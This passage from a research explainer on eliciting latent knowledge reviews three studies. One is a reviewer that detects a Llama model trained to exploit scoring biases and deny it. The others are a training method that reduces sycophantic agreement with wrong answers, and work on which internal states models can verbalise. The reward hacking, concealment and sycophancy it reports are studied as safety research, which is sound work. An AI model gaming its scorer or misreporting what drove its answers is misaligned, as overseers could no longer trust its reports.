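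They tested the method on a version of Llama that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases in the system that scores its answers, and to deny doing so. One bias favours answers that needlessly mention countries' populations. Half of the test answers exploited a bias.

| Who reviewed the answers | Exploits detected | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, before the extra training | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
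| Ordinary Llama, reading only the text | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| The second personality | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

The second personality often named the bias, which ordinary Llama had no information about. This is good evidence that it used knowledge the model had been trained to hide. A version trained without examples of gaming a scoring system also averaged 96.0%, so the result doesn't depend on training with similar faults.

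It is less clear that the reviewer reads the internal states that produced the answer. In the most accurate version, the extra weights also change how the model processes its earlier answer, so the reviewer works from new activations. When Dietz and colleagues left the original activations unchanged, the average fell to between 84.8% and 87.3%. The reviewer might also be rereading the text and recognising biases it learned about in training. This could be tested by having it review answers in which a different model exploited the same biases. If it detected those equally well, that would show it can recognise the biases, but not necessarily that it can tell whether it acted on them. That difference matters for the vault because the owner wants to know what the AI took into account when it chose a plan.

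### Training for a better evaluator

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* relies instead on what the model knows about judges. Each training example describes whoever is judging the answers, including the judge's weaknesses. When people later use the model, the description is of an ideal judge. The hope is that the model has learned to give whatever answer the described judge would reward, and knows enough about ideal judges to give the right answer for one.

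In one of the paper's two small experiments, a language model had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct. The prompt gave the judge's suggestibility, s. When the user was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for saying so and s for agreeing. In training s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and in the final test it was 0. On average, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers in that test, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. The method worked well in six of the nine training runs and failed in the other three.

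Arithmetic is an easy case because the model can do the sums, and the range of s makes it easier. Whenever s was below 1, training rewarded the model more for contradicting a wrong user than for agreeing, so a test with s at 0 only required behavior that training had already rewarded. Nobody can train a model this way to report a theft that fools every judge, because no judge would reward the true answer.

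The second experiment comes closer to that situation. Every training article about politics was slanted and came with a correct description of its slant. The researchers then asked the model for unbiased articles, which it had not seen in training. Its articles were even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without the descriptions. Before either training, the model scored 82.0%, so the descriptions prevented slightly under half of the drop.

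The problem for eliciting latent knowledge is that it's unclear what a model would take an ideal judge to be. It might be someone who knows everything the model knows. But a model that has seen only human judges, some more careful than others, could just as naturally extrapolate to the most careful human imaginable, who would check for all 100 software flaws and still miss the attack through the transistors.

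### Contents a model can and can't express

A second personality can report only what the model is able to put into words. In July 2026, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announced research on which internal states those are. The full study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looks for directions in activation space that dispose a model to say a particular word. For each layer, the researchers nudge the activation mathematically and calculate how the nudge would change the final layer, now or later in the text:

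J = average of ∂(final activation) / ∂(activation at this layer)

J is an average over 1,000 varied prompts, so that it reflects what an activation tends to make the model say in general and not its role in one particular sentence. Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the model's usual last step gives a ranking of words.

The ranking often contains words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a painting, "orange" ranked first in several layers. These words also affect what the model reports. When the model was asked to think of a sport and name it, "soccer" was near the top of the ranking and the model answered "Soccer". When the researchers swapped the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, it answered "Rugby".

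The researchers then split the model's internal vector for a concept into a part that a few of these word directions could account for and a remainder. The first part made up 6 to 7% of the vector's variance, yet swapping it between two concepts brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder at the same strength did so in 5%. When they stopped the remainder from influencing the word directions in later layers, the effect of swapping it disappeared.

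Some of this follows from the method, which defines the word directions by their effect on words. The small part might also contain all the information that matters, with the remainder mostly repeating it, because variance does not measure information. In another experiment, which bears more directly on latent knowledge, the model read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When its task was to predict that word, it chose "unacceptable", but the word "adjective" never appeared in the rankings. When its task was to name the part of speech, "adjective" appeared in the rankings at three points in the same passage. The model followed the grammar in both cases, but had the label available only when the task required it.

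A model can therefore use a property that it can't report at that moment. The predictor might use the condition of the camera this way. Asking about the camera could make it put its representation of that condition into words, which is what the owner wants. But the question could also start a new calculation that produces the answer "the camera is fine" while the forecast still depends on the tampering. Researchers could check by editing the representation that the forecast depends on. If the forecast changes but the answer doesn't, the answer didn't come from that representation.

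An external reporter has access to the whole activation, including the part that barely affects the model's own output, so it may be able to read properties that are never named in that output. But people have to train the reporter on questions and answers in human language, and they can't write these for a property that has no human name.
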